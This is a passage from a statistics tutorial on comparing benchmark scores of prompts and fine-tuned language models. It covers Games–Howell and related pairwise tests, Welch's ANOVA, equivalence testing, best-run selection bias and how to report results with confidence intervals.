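and compares it with 3.78, the cut-off for four conditions and 42 degrees of freedom. The fine-tune's lead over the baseline is 2.5 points, which gives q = 2.5 / 0.476 = 5.3. Prompt A's lead is 1.4 points, which gives q = 1.4 / 0.396 = 3.5. By this test the fine-tune beats the baseline and prompt A doesn't.

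The Games–Howell procedure keeps Tukey's idea of a cut-off from the studentized range but drops the pooled variance. For each pair of conditions, the developer does the following:

1. She calculates the standard error from those two groups alone, as in Welch's t-test: SE = √( sᵢ²/nᵢ + sⱼ²/nⱼ ).
2. She calculates the degrees of freedom ν with the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, again from those two groups.
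3. She calculates q = √2 × difference / SE and compares it with the studentized range cut-off for k conditions and ν degrees of freedom.

The √2 has the same purpose as in Tukey–Kramer. The number of conditions, k, stays at four for every pair so that the cut-off corrects for all six comparisons.

For the baseline and the fine-tune:

SE = √(1.0²/20 + 3.0²/6) = √(0.05 + 1.5) = 1.245 points

ν = 1.55² / (0.05²/19 + 1.5²/5) = 5.3

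q = 1.414 × 2.5 / 1.245 = 2.8

The cut-off for four conditions and 5.3 degrees of freedom is 5.1, so this difference isn't close to significant. For the baseline and prompt A:

SE = √(1.0²/20 + 1.2²/10) = √(0.05 + 0.144) = 0.440 points

ν = 0.194² / (0.05²/19 + 0.144²/9) = 15.5

q = 1.414 × 1.4 / 0.440 = 4.5

This time the cut-off is 4.06, so prompt A beats the baseline. Here are all six pairs:

| Pair | Difference | Tukey–Kramer q (cut-off 3.78) | Games–Howell q | Degrees of freedom | Games–Howell cut-off |
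|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and A | 1.4 | 3.5 | **4.5** | 15.5 | 4.06 |
| Baseline and B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.03 |
| Baseline and fine-tune | 2.5 | **5.3** | 2.8 | 5.3 | 5.10 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 17.9 | 4.00 |
| A and fine-tune | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.90 |
| B and fine-tune | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 4.95 |

Each procedure finds a different significant difference, shown in bold. Both disagreements arise because Tukey–Kramer uses a pooled spread of 1.45 points, which is a poor match for all four conditions. This is less than half the fine-tune's spread, so Tukey–Kramer uses a standard error of 0.67 points for the fine-tune's lead over the baseline, whereas the two groups' own spreads give 1.25. The pooled spread is also larger than the spreads of the baseline and prompt A, so the difference between those two conditions gets a standard error of 0.56 points instead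 of 0.44.

The fine-tune contributes only 5 of the 42 degrees of freedom but 45 of the total sum of squares of 87.85. Without it, the pooled spread of the other three conditions would be 1.08 points, and prompt A's q would rise to 4.8, well above the cut-off of about 3.45 for three conditions. So under Tukey–Kramer, prompt A's improvement is not significant because the developer also tested a noisy, unrelated fine-tune.

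The Games–Howell result is more reliable here. If all four true means were equal and the true spreads were those in the table, Tukey–Kramer would still report at least one difference about 20% of the time, compared with close to 5% for Games–Howell.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the two test results. Multiplying the cut-off by SE/√2 gives the half-width, so prompt A's lead is 1.4 ± 1.3 points, or 0.1 to 2.7. The fine-tune's lead is 2.5 ± 4.5, or −2.0 to 7.0. The fine-tune may well be the best of the four, but six seeds are too few to show it. About 97% of the squared standard error comes from the fine-tune, so more baseline runs would barely narrow the interval. If the fine-tune's mean and spread stayed the same, its lead would become significant with 14 seeds.

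### T2, T3, C and separate Welch tests

Four other methods use Welch's standard error for each pair. They differ from Games–Howell only in the cut-off, so it's easiest to compare them using Welch's t, the difference divided by SE. Prompt A's lead over the baseline gives t = 3.18, and the fine-tune's gives t = 2.01.

**Tamhane's T2**, which Ajit Tamhane published in 1979, runs a Welch test on each pair at a stricter threshold. It uses the threshold a at which m independent tests would have a family-wise error rate of exactly 5%:

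a = 1 − 0.95^(1/m)

For six pairs, a is 0.0085, hardly different from Bonferroni's 0.0083.

**Dunnett's T3**, one of two procedures Charles Dunnett published in 1980, replaces T2's cut-off with one from the studentized maximum modulus, the distribution that Hochberg's GT2 uses. The R help page *dunnettT3Test function* describes the calculation, which uses Welch's degrees of freedom for each pair. T3's cut-off is never higher than T2's, so there is no reason to prefer T2 when the software offers both.

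**Dunnett's C** doesn't use Welch's degrees of freedom at all. It looks up a studentized range cut-off for each of the two groups, qᵢ with nᵢ − 1 degrees of freedom and qⱼ with nⱼ − 1, and takes a weighted average:

( qᵢ × sᵢ²/nᵢ + qⱼ × sⱼ²/nⱼ ) / ( sᵢ²/nᵢ + sⱼ²/nⱼ )

The noisier mean's cut-off gets more weight. For the baseline and prompt A, the two cut-offs are 3.98 and 4.41, and their weighted average is 4.30. Dividing that average by √2 gives 3.04 on the scale of Welch's t.

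**Welch tests with Holm's correction** need only the ordinary p-value of each pair. In the example these are 0.006, 0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.42. The smallest is below its threshold of 0.0083. The next is far above its threshold of 0.01, so the procedure stops after one significant result.

| Procedure | Cut-off for baseline and A (t = 3.18) | Cut-off for baseline and fine-tune (t = 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
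| Games–Howell | 2.87 | 3.60 |
| Dunnett's T3 | 2.98 | 3.83 |
| Tamhane's T2 | 3.01 | 4.06 |
| Welch with Holm | 3.02 | 3.91 |
| Dunnett's C | 3.04 | 3.66 |

All five procedures agree about both pairs. Keeping the variances separate mattered much more than choosing among these cut-offs.

C is the strictest for prompt A but nearly the most lenient for the fine-tune. Almost all the noise in the fine-tune comparison comes from one group, so the weighted average is close to that group's own cut-off. With very large groups, C's cut-off falls to 2.57, the same as for Games–Howell, while T3's falls only to 2.63. T3 is therefore usually the better choice for small groups and C for large ones.

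Holm's procedure starts out stricter than Games–Howell, but its threshold rises to 0.0167 by the fourth of six comparisons, so it is more sensitive when several conditions really differ. Games–Howell, like Tukey–Kramer, has the advantage of simple confidence intervals.

### Welch's analysis of variance

The matching overall test is Welch's analysis of variance, from 1951. Instead of pooling the variances, it gives each condition a weight that reflects how precisely its mean is known:

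wᵢ = nᵢ / sᵢ²

With W for the sum of the weights and x̃ for the weighted average of the means, the statistic is

F = [ Σ wᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̃)² / (k − 1) ] / [ 1 + 2(k − 2)/(k² − 1) × Λ ]

where Λ = Σ (1 − wᵢ/W)² / (nᵢ − 1). The denominator is a correction for having estimated the weights from small groups. The reference distribution is F with k − 1 and (k² − 1)/(3Λ) degrees of freedom.

The weights in the example are 20 for the baseline, 6.9 for prompt A, 8.3 for prompt B and 0.67 for the fine-tune. The fine-tune has 13% of the scores but less than 2% of the weight. The weighted average is 62.46, Λ is 0.341, and

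F = (13.30 / 3) / (1 + 0.267 × 0.341) = 4.43 / 1.09 = 4.1

with 3 and 14.7 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.03. The ordinary analysis of variance gives F = 5.4 and p = 0.003. It looks more convincing mainly because it treats the fine-tune's high mean as much more precise than it is.

Minitab's *Methods and formulas for multiple comparisons in One-Way ANOVA*, the documentation for a commercial statistics program, pairs this test with Games–Howell. The developer doesn't have to run this test before comparing pairs, just as with the ordinary analysis of variance.

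### How well Games–Howell controls false positives

Unlike Tukey–Kramer, Games–Howell has no proof that its family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. The studentized range assumes that all pairs share one estimate of the noise. If that estimate is too low, several pairs can give false positives in the same experiment, but the experiment counts only once toward the family-wise rate. Games–Howell uses separate estimates, which spreads the false positives over more experiments and can raise the rate.

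The family-wise error rate can't rise far, because it is never more than the sum of the error rates for the separate pairs. If the spreads are equal and Welch's approximation holds, that sum is about 7% for four groups of six scores and about 9% for four groups of three.

Games and Howell (1976) reached a compatible conclusion in the original simulation, *Pairwise Multiple Comparison Procedures with Unequal N's and/or Variances*. They compared three ways of testing every pair under various group sizes and variances. When group sizes were unequal but all at least six, only the method with separate variances satisfactorily controlled the false positive rate, both for each pair and across all pairs. With groups as small as three, they called control "dubious even with this statistic."

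Many fine-tuning comparisons have three seeds, so this warning applies to them directly.

Later work confirmed that Games–Howell occasionally raises the family-wise error rate, though only modestly. Liu's review cites Tamhane (1979), among others, for this risk. Dunnett's T3 and C offered stricter alternatives. Games, Keselman and Rogan (1983), in *A Review of Simultaneous Pairwise Multiple Comparisons*, concluded that methods that assume equal variances are not robust when the variances differ. They recommended choosing between Games–Howell and procedures by Dunnett and Cochran.

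*An Updated Recommendation for Multiple Comparisons*, by Sauder and DeMars, is the broadest comparison of the standard options. They tested all 18 pairwise procedures in the statistics program SPSS on simulated data with three, five or seven groups. Each group had either 60 scores or between 20 and 100, and the variances were either equal or differed by a factor of up to seven. Some of the true means were equal and others were not, so each experiment could produce both false positives and missed differences. They repeated each of the 15 designs 1,000 times.

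Only Games–Howell, T2, T3 and C controlled false positives adequately in every design. When the smallest group had the largest variance, the other procedures failed in at least some designs, and the highest false positive rate among the 18 was 48%. Those 18 include procedures such as Fisher's least significant difference, which barely correct for multiple comparisons. Games–Howell had slightly more power than the other three.

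In these simulations, estimating variances separately barely reduced power when the variances were equal. With three groups of 60, Games–Howell detected a difference of 0.6 standard deviations 78% of the time, and Tukey's test detected it 78% to 79% of the time. With seven groups, Games–Howell detected it 60% to 63% of the time and Tukey's test 61% to 64%.

Games–Howell raises the cut-off more when one group has only six seeds. In the earlier example of four prompts with equal spreads, it would require a difference of about 2.2 points between the groups of 20 and 6, compared with 1.87 for Tukey–Kramer. For the two groups of ten, its cut-off is only about 6% higher than Tukey–Kramer's. The larger increase comes from estimating a spread from six scores instead of 46, so it shrinks quickly as the smallest group grows.

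### Why some simulations favour Tukey's test

*Choosing the best pairwise comparisons of means from non-normal populations* (2010) compared five procedures in a simulation, using scores with realistic departures from a bell curve and variance ratios of up to 64 to 1. Tukey's test, run only after a significant F-test, controlled false positives most robustly, ahead of Games–Howell after the same F-test. The study suggests that Tukey's test might do best after an overall test that allows for unequal variances.

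All the groups in this study were the same size, according to its title, so its variance ratio of 64 is a less harsh test than it seems next to the seven to one used by Sauder and DeMars. With equal groups, pooling can understate a standard error by a factor of at most √(k/2), and running an overall test first removes some of the remaining false positives. The result doesn't carry over to 20 baseline runs and six seeds, where that limit doesn't apply.

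Departures from a normal distribution also hurt Games–Howell more than tests that pool variance across all groups, as they do Welch's t-test. Games–Howell estimates each group's variance from that group's scores alone, so it has less information about rare bad scores.

The disagreement also depends on whether the simulated means are all equal. In *Pairwise Comparisons of Means when Distributions are Normal Mixtures with Unequal Variance*, Whiteside and Eakin simulated four groups of 5, 10 or 15 scores each, repeating each of 252 designs 500,000 times. One method was the usual F-test followed by Tukey–Kramer. The other was an overall test that allows for unequal variances, followed by Games–Howell. Both used the slightly lower Hayter–Fisher cut-off in the pairwise step.

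When the means were all equal and the scores were non-normal with unequal variances, the Games–Howell version gave fewer false positives at every group size. When some means differed, it did worse on nearly every measure, including the false discovery rate. This is probably because, with equal means, the overall test stops most experiments before the pairwise step, so the simulation largely measures how well the overall test performs. When a real difference makes the overall test significant, the pairwise step alone has to control the remaining errors, and its cut-off leaves no margin.

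These results are averages over very different designs, and they apply to Games–Howell with a lowered cut-off rather than the standard version. They are a good reason not to combine Games–Howell with the Hayter–Fisher shortcut. The designs also used equal group sizes, so the results, like those of the 64 to 1 study, don't cover the case where pooling fails worst.

### Newer robust procedures

Liu's simulation compared the classical tests with two newer families of methods, using three groups and 51 combinations of group sizes and variances. The classical tests did well with equal groups but gave too many false positives, or lost power, in other designs. Games–Howell limited false positives but had lower power. Liu prefers Tukey's test combined with a sandwich estimator, which estimates standard errors without assuming equal variances. Versions of this estimator include HC2 and HC3.

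For separate groups of runs, the HC2 sandwich estimator estimates the variance of each mean as s²/n, as Welch does. The HC3 version uses s²/(n − 1), which is slightly larger. Tukey's test with HC2 therefore has the same standard errors as Games–Howell, so any extra power must come from a lower cut-off.

The sandwich method uses the same degrees of freedom for every pair. For the developer's four conditions that would be 42, and the cut-off for Welch's t would be at most 2.67. The Games–Howell cut-off for the baseline and the fine-tune is higher, at 3.60, because nearly all the noise in that difference comes from six seeds. With HC2 and a cut-off of 2.67, this pair alone would give a false positive at least 4% of the time, when the limit for all six pairs together is 5%.

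With groups of 30 or 50, as in many of Liu's designs, the degrees of freedom hardly matter and the sandwich method is a reasonable choice. But in reviewing earlier work, Liu advises against it for small totals, such as 60 observations in four groups, and the developer has only 46 observations.

The plug-in procedure suits small groups better. Like Games–Howell, it gives each pair its own degrees of freedom, but it also uses the estimated variances to calculate how strongly the comparisons are correlated and sets the cut-offs accordingly. In a simulation by Hasler (2013) that Liu describes, with three groups and 100,000 repetitions, Games–Howell was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, depending on the design, while the plug-in procedure stayed at the intended error rate. In a later simulation by Hasler, with as few as two observations in the smallest group, the plug-in procedure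 was also too lenient when that group was the noisiest, but it recovered faster than HC3 as the group grew.

Other work supports using Welch's statistic in procedures that test the pairs in steps, as Holm's does. Cribbie (2003), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons*, used Welch statistics throughout and measured how often each procedure found exactly the right pattern, detecting every real difference and no false ones. The designs had four or seven groups, averaging 10 to 25 scores each, and variance ratios of up to eight to one. Among procedures that control the family-wise error rate, Tukey's and Bonferroni's found the right pattern least often. Cribbie didn't include Holm's procedure, but its threshold also relaxes as testing proceeds, which is the feature that helped the better procedures.

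Switching to ranks or resampling doesn't remove the problem of unequal spreads. *The effects of nonnormality on parametric, nonparametric and model comparison approaches* found that the Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends Mann–Whitney to several groups, worked well with equal variances but not with unequal ones. Welch's statistic in a stepwise procedure controlled errors well, with either ordinary means or trimmed means, which leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores. *Pairwise multiple comparison tests when data are nonnormal* (Keselman, Cribbie and Wilcox) found that a stepwise bootstrap gave far too many false positives when the smallest groups had the largest variances.

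With six seeds, trimming 20% from each end drops the best and worst scores, so a single collapsed model would no longer affect the mean.

### Software that uses the name differently

The developer should check which procedure her software runs under the name Games–Howell. *Games-Howell Post-Hoc Test*, a help page for the R package visStatistics, describes a function that calculates Welch's statistic and degrees of freedom for each pair, then adjusts the p-values with Holm's method. This is a sound procedure, but it is Welch tests with Holm's correction rather than Games–Howell. Another R function, *games_howell_test*, and the Python library Pingouin both use the studentized range. The help page for *games_howell_test* notes that no further correction is necessary.

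The two methods can disagree on the same data. If prompt A had averaged 63.3% instead of 63.4%, its t would have been 2.95, which is above the Games–Howell cut-off of 2.87 but below the 3.02 needed at Holm's first step. A developer who corrected the Games–Howell p-values a second time, because her software offers the option, would lose still more power.

The help page for *gamesHowellTest* in PMCMRplus, a third R package, defines the cut-off using m, the number of pairs. The studentized range needs k, the number of conditions, which Minitab's documentation uses. Using m would raise the cut-off for the baseline and prompt A from 4.06 to 4.58, and the difference would no longer be significant. The mistake may be only in the help page.

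The developer can use the four-condition example to check the software. The R function *games_howell.test* needs only the group sizes, means and standard deviations. For other software, the developer can make up scores that match these values. For the baseline and prompt A, a studentized range with four conditions gives a p-value of about 0.03, and Holm's correction gives about 0.04.

### Choosing a procedure

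The developer should choose based on what she knows about the conditions. Running Levene's test first works no better here than it does with two conditions. Different prompts for the same model will probably have similar spreads if their scores are similar. Spreads will probably differ if the comparison mixes prompts with fine-tunes, or scores near 60% with scores near 95%.

The group sizes below are numbers of independent scores, which for a training recipe means training runs.

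| Group sizes | Spreads | Procedure for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or unequal | Good reason to expect equal spreads | Tukey–Kramer |
| Six or more in every group | Different or unknown | Games–Howell |
| Six or more in every group, and confidence intervals don't matter | Different or unknown | Welch tests with Holm |
| Three to five in some groups | Different or unknown | Dunnett's T3, or Welch tests with Holm; only large differences will show |
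| Fifty or more in every group | Different or unknown | Games–Howell or Dunnett's C, with nearly identical results |
| One or two in some groups | Different or unknown | None is reliable; collect more scores for those groups first |

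## Reading and reporting the result

A report should give the difference in percentage points and its confidence interval first, then the p-value. For the developer's first experiment, with five runs of each prompt, the result would read "The new prompt scored 2.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 4.3; Welch's t-test, p = 0.08)." Unlike the p-value alone, the interval shows how large or small the true gain could be.

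Miller suggests a table with one row per benchmark that gives the difference, its standard error in brackets and the 95% interval. Galleon's lead on MATH, for instance, appears as +2.5 (0.7), with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8.

### Standardized effect sizes

Many guides also recommend reporting a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Standardizing is less useful for benchmarks than in psychology, where a point on one questionnaire isn't comparable to a point on another. A percentage point on a benchmark already has a meaning, and the developer has more than one standard deviation to choose from.

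Dividing her 2-point gain by the spread between runs (1.58 points) gives d = 1.3, which counts as a large effect. Dividing it by the spread between answers to single questions (about 49 points) gives d = 0.04, which is well below the threshold for a small effect.

Cohen's d calculated from run-to-run spread is most misleading when that spread is tiny. In the DASA experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a lead of 0.68 points on MMLU came with spreads of about 0.16 points, so d is 4.4, more than five times the threshold for a large effect. A benchmark with four times as many similar questions would halve the spread and double d, with no change in either model. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) tells pharmacologists to ignore Cohen's labels because effects in their experiments are routinely much larger than the ones he had in mind.

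Cliff's δ has the additional problem that it can't exceed 1. In Ortin's comparison of two models on HumanEval, the gap was 11 points and δ was 1. A gap of 7 points with the same spreads would have given about 0.997.

Cohen's d is still useful for planning the number of runs and for predicting how often one run of the new prompt would score higher than one run of the old (about 82% of the time at d = 1.3), but it doesn't show whether the gain is worth having.

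### Showing that nothing important changed

The developer often hopes to find no difference, for example after switching to a cheaper version of a model. A non-significant result can't establish that there is none. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in nearly all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

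No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but one can show that it is smaller than some margin. The developer first chooses the margin M, the largest difference she would be willing to ignore. She then runs two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. One tests whether the true difference could be as low as −M, and the other whether it could be as high as +M:

t₁ = (difference + M) / SE

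t₂ = (difference − M) / SE

If t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ significantly below it, each at the 5% level, she can call the conditions equivalent within M. She can take the standard error and degrees of freedom from Welch's test.

The coding agent scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at temperature zero. The difference was 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.61. With 16 degrees of freedom, the one-sided cut-off for t is 1.75.

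| Margin | t₁ | t₂ | Larger p-value | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.77 | −2.79 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 1 point | 2.13 | −1.15 | 0.13 | No |

The two settings are equivalent within 2 points but not within 1. A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer with less work: 0.3 ± 1.75 × 0.61, or −0.8 to 1.4 points, lies inside ±2 but not inside ±1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end. The true difference can't be beyond both ends of the equivalence range at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

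She has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise she could see that the interval extends to 1.4 points, then choose a margin of 1.5 and announce equivalence. If she also publishes the interval, readers can apply their own margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points and also reported the results for 3 and 7.

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found 12 models equivalent in the two languages. Four of those models also differed significantly between the languages on a McNemar test, by up to 4.8 points. Both results are correct, but someone choosing a model for Korean users may well care about a difference of 4.8 points.

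Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a margin should use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This is a bad fallback for model evaluations, because researchers who collect the fewest runs get the widest margin.

Equivalence tests need slightly more runs than ordinary tests. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about 10 runs per condition for a margin of 2 points and 39 for a margin of 1 point. An ordinary test needs about 9 runs per condition for the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

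*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None of the claimants had declared an equivalence margin in advance, so Singh says the claims can't be checked against a standard the claimants had set, but doesn't call any of them false.

One of Singh's experiments shows how much data such a claim needs. Two versions of the same model, compressed in different ways, scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 mathematics questions, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the answers. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That is too few, because the formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, and both must succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time. Lakens's version of the formula allows for this and gives about 3,800 questions.

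### When the claim is about safety

The less a developer tests a model, the easier it is to report that "fine-tuning did not significantly change the model's safety score", because a small, noisy experiment rarely finds a significant change. With an equivalence test, the developer instead needs enough data to show that any change is small.

In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the share of unsafe requests a fine-tuned model fulfilled varied by 9 percentage points across five training seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Suppose a developer trains five models whose scores vary that much and finds them, on average, 1 point more harmful than the original, whose score we treat as exact. The p-value is about 0.6, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 4.8 points, so harmfulness may have risen by nearly 5 points, or 21 more fulfilled requests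 out of 440.

Only an increase in harm matters here, so of the two one-sided tests she needs only the one against the upper margin, which is called a non-inferiority test. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point increase if the true increase is zero, she would need about 25 training runs. Few developers will train that many times, but they can still publish the interval instead of the word "unchanged".

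Even a passed equivalence test applies only to the benchmark and judge that produced the scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to safety questions, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, an error that more runs can't fix. Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or less safe also depended on the benchmark and the judge.

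Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the average the same. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A safety report should therefore also list how many requests went from refused to fulfilled and how many went from fulfilled to refused.

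### Reporting the best run

All of the methods so far assume that the developer reports every run. If she reports only the best one, its score will on average be too high. For bell-shaped scores, the expected excess depends only on the number of runs and the spread:

| Runs to choose from | Expected excess of the best run | At a spread of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 points |
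| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.6 points |

The best of five runs of an unchanged system would therefore score about 1.7 points above its long-run mean. Comparing the best of five runs from each condition is fair only if the spreads are equal. If two equally good conditions had spreads of 1 and 3 points, the noisier one would appear to lead by 2.3 points.

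In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how much a score can change with the random seed. They had found that many open models' claimed improvements over DeepSeek's R1-Distill models were hard to reproduce. They ran four of the R1-Distill models with 16 seeds each on tests including AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The model with 7 billion parameters scored between 41.7% and 65.0%, and the one with 14 billion scored between 58.1% and 76.2%, so the smaller model's best run beat the larger model's worst.

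The published scores agree well with the table above. The 16 results for the smaller model have a mean of 55.1% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points. With that spread, the best of 16 should be about 10 points above the mean, and it was 9.9 points above.

Each of those scores averaged 16 answers per question, but all 16 used the same seed, so they were mostly copies of each other. For this model, the average stopped changing after one or two answers. When Zhu and colleagues used a fresh seed for every answer and averaged 64 of them, two repetitions of the whole experiment gave 54.4% and 55.8%.

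Other choices in the setup also shifted the scores, and more runs don't average out these shifts. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between published versions of the AIME questions, which handle the diagrams differently. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. A gap between a developer's result and a rival model's published score may therefore come from these choices, so Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning the rival model under identical conditions and reporting a stable average instead of a peak.

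The phrase "strategic overclaiming" in the study's subtitle goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that someone could produce an apparent gain without improving a model, but not how many published gains came about this way or whether anyone did it on purpose.

Sorting a leaderboard is also a form of selection, even when nobody picks a favourite run. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score, using 173 models on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly resampled the tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far each new winner exceeded its own original score. They estimated that the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were about 0.9 points too high. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven are weak evidence of progress, though not necessarily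 false, because the previous leader's score had also benefited from luck.

Automated prompt improvement repeats the selection many times. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models write four new versions of their own instructions at each step and keep the best if it beat the current one. When every step used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions the process had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

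### Significant results from small experiments

Suppose a new prompt truly adds 1 point, scores are known to have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, and a developer runs each prompt three times. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/3) = 1.22 points, so an observed difference must be at least 1.96 × 1.22 = 2.4 points to be significant at the 5% level, which is more than twice the true gain.

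The experiment has a power of about 13%. When the result is significant, the observed difference averages about 3 points, three times the real gain. About one in 50 significant results shows a drop instead of a gain.

Gelman and Carlin call these two problems Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. The exaggeration ratio is the factor by which significant results overstate the effect. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that this ratio depends only on the true effect divided by its standard error. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a study of clinical trials, gives a ratio of 2.9 at a power of 13%, in line with the example. With 36 runs per prompt, the power is about 80% and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

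The same errors occur when the observations are questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculated them for comparisons of language-processing models and found that they are larger when the test set is smaller, the models are closer in accuracy, or the models agree on fewer answers.

The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results. A developer who reports every comparison with its interval, significant or not, doesn't overstate the effects on average. If she finds a surprisingly large gain with three runs, she should collect new runs and estimate the gain from those alone.

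### Error bars in charts

An error bar can show the standard deviation, the standard error or the 95% interval. These are all three for the developer's first experiment, where the difference had a p-value of 0.08:

| Error bar | Old prompt | New prompt | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation | 59.4 to 62.6 | 61.4 to 64.6 | Yes |
| ± 1 standard error | 60.3 to 61.7 | 62.3 to 63.7 | No |
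| 95% interval | 59.0 to 63.0 | 61.0 to 65.0 | Yes |

Error bars should show the standard deviation when a reader wants to know how much single runs vary, perhaps because she will run the system only once. For the precision of a mean, the 95% confidence interval is better than the standard error. When two equal standard-error bars from large samples just touch, the p-value is 0.16, so a small gap between them can still leave the difference insignificant at the 5% level. Most readers will take any gap as proof of a difference. Arawjo reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they nearly always plot standard errors, often without a label.

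With 95% intervals, people can make the opposite mistake and assume that overlap means the difference isn't significant. Two intervals of equal width that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so intervals can overlap noticeably when the difference is significant. If two prompts average 61.0% and 62.6% over ten runs each, with standard deviations of 1.5 points, their intervals overlap (59.9 to 62.1 and 61.5 to 63.7), but the p-value is 0.03.

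Overlap between intervals is an even worse guide when both conditions answered the same questions, because separate intervals ignore the pairing. For the small Llama model that lost 0.79 points with an 8-bit cache, the interval around each score is about ±0.6 points, so the two overlap, but the loss was 4.2 standard errors in the paired test.

A chart that compares conditions should therefore plot the differences between them, each with its interval, and a line at zero. If the developer declared an equivalence margin, she can draw that too.

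### A sample report

The four conditions that illustrated the Games–Howell procedure can serve as an example of a complete report. (The details about planning and exclusions are invented.)

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does any of three changes raise the average score on this fixed set of 500 questions? |
| Unit repeated | Evaluation runs for the prompts; training runs with different seeds for the fine-tune, each evaluated once |
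| Runs per condition | Baseline 20, prompt A 10, prompt B 10, fine-tune 6; numbers fixed in advance |
| Exclusions | A server outage stopped one run of prompt B, and a complete rerun replaced it; no exclusions based on scores |
| Means and spreads | Baseline 62.0 (1.0), prompt A 63.4 (1.2), prompt B 62.6 (1.1), fine-tune 64.5 (3.0) |
| Test | Games–Howell, two-sided, because retraining probably adds to the spread |
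| Family | All six pairs, chosen before the first run |
| Correction | Included in the Games–Howell cut-off; 5% family-wise error rate |

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval, corrected for six pairs | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A − baseline | 1.4 | 0.1 to 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Prompt B − baseline | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tune − baseline | 2.5 | −2.0 to 7.0 | 0.3 |
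| Prompt A − prompt B | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tune − prompt A | 1.1 | −3.3 to 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tune − prompt B | 1.9 | −2.6 to 6.4 | 0.5 |

Ortin's reporting standard also includes the details needed to repeat the work: the exact model version, temperature, prompts, dates, benchmark version and scoring procedure. Singh recommends releasing the answers to individual questions so that others can run their own paired tests.

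An analyst would report the result in words as "On these 500 questions, prompt A scored 1.4 points higher than the baseline (95% interval 0.1 to 2.7, p = 0.03). The fine-tuning recipe averaged 2.5 points higher, but with six training runs the interval extends from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so we don't yet know whether it helps."
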